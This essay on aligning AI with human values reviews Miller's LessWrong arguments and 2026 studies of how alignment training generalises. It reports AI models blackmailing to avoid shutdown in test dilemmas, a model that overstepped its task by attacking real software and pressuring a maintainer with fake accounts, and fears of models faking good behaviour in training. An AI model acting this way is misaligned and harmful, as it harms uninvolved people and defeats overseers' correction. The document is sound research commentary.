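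Models also treat some trade-offs as taboo. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025) ran four models 15 times each through dilemmas that psychologists had used with people. When a sacred value competed with an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit, the models protected the sacred value in all 60 runs and rated the decision as easy. In tragic trade-offs, where both values are sacred, people tend to split about evenly. The models rated these decisions as hard but chose the same option in 52 of the 60 runs, such as putting workers' safety ahead of reducing pollution. With so few dilemmas, the result may depend on the particular options.

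In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues found the same decisiveness when models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Across 14 cases, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the answers from eight models. The models also rarely chose the option to flip a coin. Consistency alone is not a mistake, in a person or a model. But the models sometimes disagreed with most people, for example about how much it should matter that a patient has dependants. An assistant that settles such questions by itself may never discover that its owner would have chosen differently.

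### Understanding values and acting on them

In 2023, before these studies appeared, people on LessWrong argued over what language models' grasp of human values meant for older fears about AI. One fear was that human values are too complex to get into a machine. Some argued that if models could already understand people's preferences, complexity could not be the problem.

A pessimist replied that understanding values is different from acting on them. When an AI has false beliefs, its failed predictions expose the error, but an AI that does not care about human welfare can predict the economy just as well as one that does. A critic answered that trainers can correct bad conduct by penalising it, just as they penalise false statements. The pessimist objected that an AI with some unrelated goal might still behave well in training, simply because it had worked out what its trainers wanted.

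*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with the critic and goes further, arguing that language models learn values along with knowledge because they learn to imitate human reasoning, in which a good answer has to be both correct and morally acceptable. This may explain why models give ethical answers by default, but more recent evidence shows that a model can know a norm without following it.

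For *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), He, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories, such as the Chinese taboo against giving a man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. They asked models about each taboo directly, and then asked innocent-looking questions that invited the models to overlook it. In English, GPT-4o-mini recognised but violated 68% of the taboos, and recognised and respected only 27%. GPT-4o-mini is a small and fairly old model. Another OpenAI model wrote the candidate questions and graded the answers, though its grades agreed well with human ones.

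Overlooking a taboo is more like absent-mindedness than pursuing a hidden goal, so these results don't test the pessimist's deeper worry. Training also narrowed the gap. When He and colleagues trained a model only on examples of the trick questions, it violated far fewer taboos but started detecting taboos where there were none. They report that adding material from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, reduced these false alarms. With the combined training, the share of taboos that one small model recognised but violated in English fell from 63% to 22%.

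## Does alignment depend on knowing human values in this detail?

Training a model to respect taboos makes it a better assistant, but many alignment researchers would not consider this their main job. In a comment on Miller's essay on disagreement, the user mic wrote that alignment isn't really about satisfying the preferences of a certain set of people. In mic's view, an aligned AI is honest, does not seek power or try to take control of humanity, learns from feedback, and is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. An AI could have all these properties regardless of its owner's taboos.

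A commenter on the essay about religion wrote that most alignment work is closer to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, than to teaching a model particular values. The commenter argued that researchers would do the same work in the same way if they thought more highly of religion.

Both comments reflect a view about priorities. Many researchers think nobody yet knows how to stop a very powerful AI from killing large numbers of people. According to the second commenter, many also believe that this is most of the problem, and that once an AI leaves everyone alive, making it one that everyone likes is relatively easy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets similar priorities. Its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why, puts not undermining legitimate human oversight ahead of broader ethical values.

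Miller was puzzled because he had thought the whole point of alignment was to match what people want. He also wrote that he saw no reason why stopping AI from killing everyone should be easier than getting it to please everyone, although the commenter had said many researchers think it is harder. He again demanded tests on every type of value, and in the essay on the body he added that the results would have to satisfy regulators, religious leaders and anti-AI activists as well as safety experts.

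Miller has not always asked for this much detail. In a comment under the essay on disagreement, he wrote that product recommendation engines can already learn one person's preferences "pretty well", and that groups are the hard case. But those engines mostly learn what people like to buy and watch, and in his essay on value types he warns against generalising from such tastes to the rest of a person's values.

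Suppose the working mother's shibari ropes arrive while her own mother is visiting, and the visitor asks the household AI what is in the parcel. An honest, corrigible AI with no interest in power might simply tell her, and correcting it afterwards would not undo the disclosure. To know when to keep quiet, the AI has to understand that people are more private about their sexual preferences than about their taste in pastry. Mic's list of properties is therefore not enough for a good assistant. But this mistake only embarrasses one woman, so it does not show that preventing a catastrophe requires a theory of value types.

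### Heaven and the liver

Miller thought religion would show the limits of general methods. When AI researchers discuss human values, he wrote, they usually talk about staying alive, ordering a pizza or not knocking over a vase. Religious values can be very different. Buddhism teaches people not to be attached to their preferences, so a devout Buddhist asked to teach an AI his preferences might show little interest and ask for a reminder to meditate.

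Devout Christians and Muslims want above all to go to heaven, and Miller argued that nothing an AI could do for them in this life would matter even a trillionth as much. An AI that learns from rewards would need feedback on who reached heaven, which it cannot get. He concluded that developers who cannot align AI with these values have not solved the alignment problem.

This is a good argument against learning such values by trial and error. But a priest has no data from the afterlife either, and he can still help his parishioners live as their church teaches. An AI could do much the same by relying on scripture, doctrine and what the believer says.

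The size of the reward is a bigger problem. If heaven is worth a trillion times more than anything on earth, an AI that maximises expected utility should tell Martin to give his church everything he owns for a tiny improvement in his chances of getting there, yet few believers live that way. As with Yusuf's taboo, representing the value as one enormous number leads to bad advice. Miller was no more than 70% confident in any of the essay's arguments, and he still wanted heavy investment in aligning AI with secular values.

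The essay on the body broadens the idea of a value further. Miller argued that the body's regulating systems have goals in the same limited sense that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room within a range of temperatures. An AI couldn't learn these goals by asking, so it would have to learn them from biology and medicine.

In one of Miller's cases, a teenage girl with anorexia tells her AI that she is overweight and shouldn't eat today, while her body is signaling that she could soon die of an abnormal heart rhythm. He asks whether the AI should give more weight to her stated preferences or to her body's revealed preferences.

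Miller defended this way of speaking in a comment. He wrote that people who see purposes in lifeless matter are projecting them, but that biologists discover something real when they find that an adaptation evolved to promote survival and reproduction. He is right that organs have functions, but it doesn't follow that an AI should serve those functions. Human bodies evolved to reproduce, yet nobody would call an AI misaligned for reminding its owner to take a contraceptive pill.

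Miller also accepts that the brain's values should sometimes override the body's, for example when a terminally ill patient in severe pain has signed a living will. Choosing between them then requires a standard other than the body's goals, and the obvious candidate is the person's own interests. Those interests also explain the anorexia case, without any need to say that the girl's organs have values. She needs to eat because starvation could end a life that she would probably be glad of once she recovered.

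The essay makes more sense as an argument about what an AI needs to know. Miller imagines a martial artist who tells a robot sparring partner to come at her as hard as it can. The robot has to know that she is exaggerating, and also how much pressure would break her elbow, which she could hardly tell it herself. Miller also uses the body to answer people who think preventing catastrophe should come first. He argues that keeping everyone alive means ranking some bodily interests above stated preferences. That may be so, but an AI can refrain from killing people without a detailed theory of those interests.

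### Aligning too closely

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI on LessWrong, agreed that religious values were a serious difficulty for alignment. But he had the opposite worry, that an AI might align with those values "blindly" and lock people into their current religious beliefs because people seem to value faith. He tentatively suggested that an AI that understood good reasoning could encourage people to reason well, and that they might then give up false beliefs and the values based on them.

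Miller replied that researchers should be honest about whether they want AI to support people's values as they are or as someone thinks they should be. He called the second project moral enhancement and said one could equally call it political indoctrination.

Wei Dai distinguished encouraging good methods of reasoning from pushing particular conclusions, such as a view on redistributing income. But he admitted that nobody yet understood good reasoning well enough, and that there was little chance anyone would before AI reached human level. In practice he expected indoctrination, because institutions have strong incentives to pursue it.

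Miller agreed about the likely outcome and predicted that AI systems would either adopt people's values as they are, including their tribalism and hypocrisy, or promote values that powerful elites had approved. He also doubted that Wei Dai's distinction would satisfy religious people, since many of them would rank faith above reason and revelation above observation.

The exchange points to a distinction missing from Miller's six types of value, between values that depend on beliefs that could be false and values that don't. If a woman goes to Mass because she believes that God requires it, evidence about God bears on whether she should go. Her liking for chocolate croissants doesn't depend on such a belief. An AI that treats both as fixed preferences will never challenge her faith, while one that treats her faith as an error to correct will impose its developers' views. Sorting her values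 into types shows that developers face this choice, but not which option they should take.

### How far does alignment training carry over?

Miller calls for tests on the assumption that a method can succeed with some values and fail unnoticed with others. Several studies from 2026 examine the related question of whether good behaviour learned in one kind of situation carries over to another.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a failure in earlier Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried different kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They measured the training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

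| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

In the training conversations, a person faced the dilemma and the model only advised her, whereas in the test the model had to act. Yet the advice worked as well as 28 times as much data that resembled the test. The reasoning in the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to better fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

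In their broader automated audits, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. This cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Miller could cite the audits, because a developer who looked only at the dilemmas would have overestimated how much the first kind of training had solved. But the advice and the stories count against the idea that training must cover every case. Kutasov and colleagues write that nobody could list every situation in which a model might misbehave, and their best results came from teaching it why some actions are better than others. Variety still helped, as results improved when they added tools and more complicated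 instructions to the training conversations, even though the model never needed the tools.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more grounds for optimism. In this project, AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But people had already identified all ten problems and learned to measure them, while Miller is concerned with the types of value that nobody has thought to test.

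Anthropic's interpretability team is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He added that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers may become less able to catch problems by reading a model's reasoning. If so, testing will become harder and more necessary.

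An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how little a model's stated values can reveal. In July 2026 the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attack did no real-world harm.

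In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

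Nobody needs a theory of value types to know that attacking a stranger's software is wrong, so the incident supports the researchers who want to secure basic restraint first. It also supports Miller's insistence on testing, provided that the tests measure what a model does, because a questionnaire about harm would have made Mythos 5 look safer than it was.

None of these studies compares Miller's types of value. They vary the situation, the kind of training data or the kind of misbehaviour, and they mostly concern rules that nearly everyone accepts. To test Miller's claim, researchers could train a model on people's choices of food and films and measure how much less accurately it predicts the same people's religious, sexual and political values. If its accuracy hardly dropped, his warning about general methods would be much weaker.

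### A more hopeful use of evolutionary psychology

Evolutionary psychology makes Miller pessimistic about simple alignment methods. In a comment, he complained that shard theory "radically under-estimates the diversity, complexity, and adaptiveness" of evolved human motives. Another LessWrong contributor has drawn a more hopeful conclusion from the same science. He argues that human values are complex but not mysterious, because evolution produced them and a description of them fits into a genome of about four gigabytes. Scientists can make and test predictions about them.

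He proposes that value learning should aim at the evolved mechanisms behind moral intuitions that the great majority of people share. This standard would rank some outcomes but leave others unranked where people disagree. It would also include simple tastes, such as a liking for flowers, which an AI that plans cities should take into account.

The contributor wants an AI that cares about human survival but makes no claim to its own. The proposal does not involve giving an AI human motives. People evolved to protect themselves, and an AI that copied this would resist being shut down.

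A critic pointed out that evolution also gave people ambition, a desire to dominate and loyalty to their own tribe. The critic argued that concern for all of humanity is a late development, so an AI that took its values from evolutionary psychology might learn to favour one group over another. The contributor answered that people also evolved the ability to reflect on their instincts and revise those that no longer serve them. But then the AI needs a way to tell which revisions are improvements, which is close to the problem Wei Dai thought nobody had solved.

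Part of the proposal's simplicity also comes from leaving out what worried Miller. Shared instincts may explain why the working mother wants her baby to be safe, but they explain much less about why she goes to Mass or wants criminal justice reform. Those values depend more on culture and personal history, and people disagree about them. An AI built on the proposal might be safe for her to live with and still misunderstand much of what she cares about.

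In his essay on the body, Miller concluded more cautiously that if people need longer to understand the body's values than to build AI that matches human intelligence, they should stop for a "Long Reflection" before going ahead. His criticism of the field later became harsher. In 2022 Miller, an atheist, called its neglect of religion a blind spot. In a later talk to a conservative audience about the dangers of AI, he listed rationalists, the community around LessWrong, among the groups he said were trying to destroy religion. One LessWrong reader objected that this would lead his listeners to dismiss many of the people who had worked hardest on AI safety.
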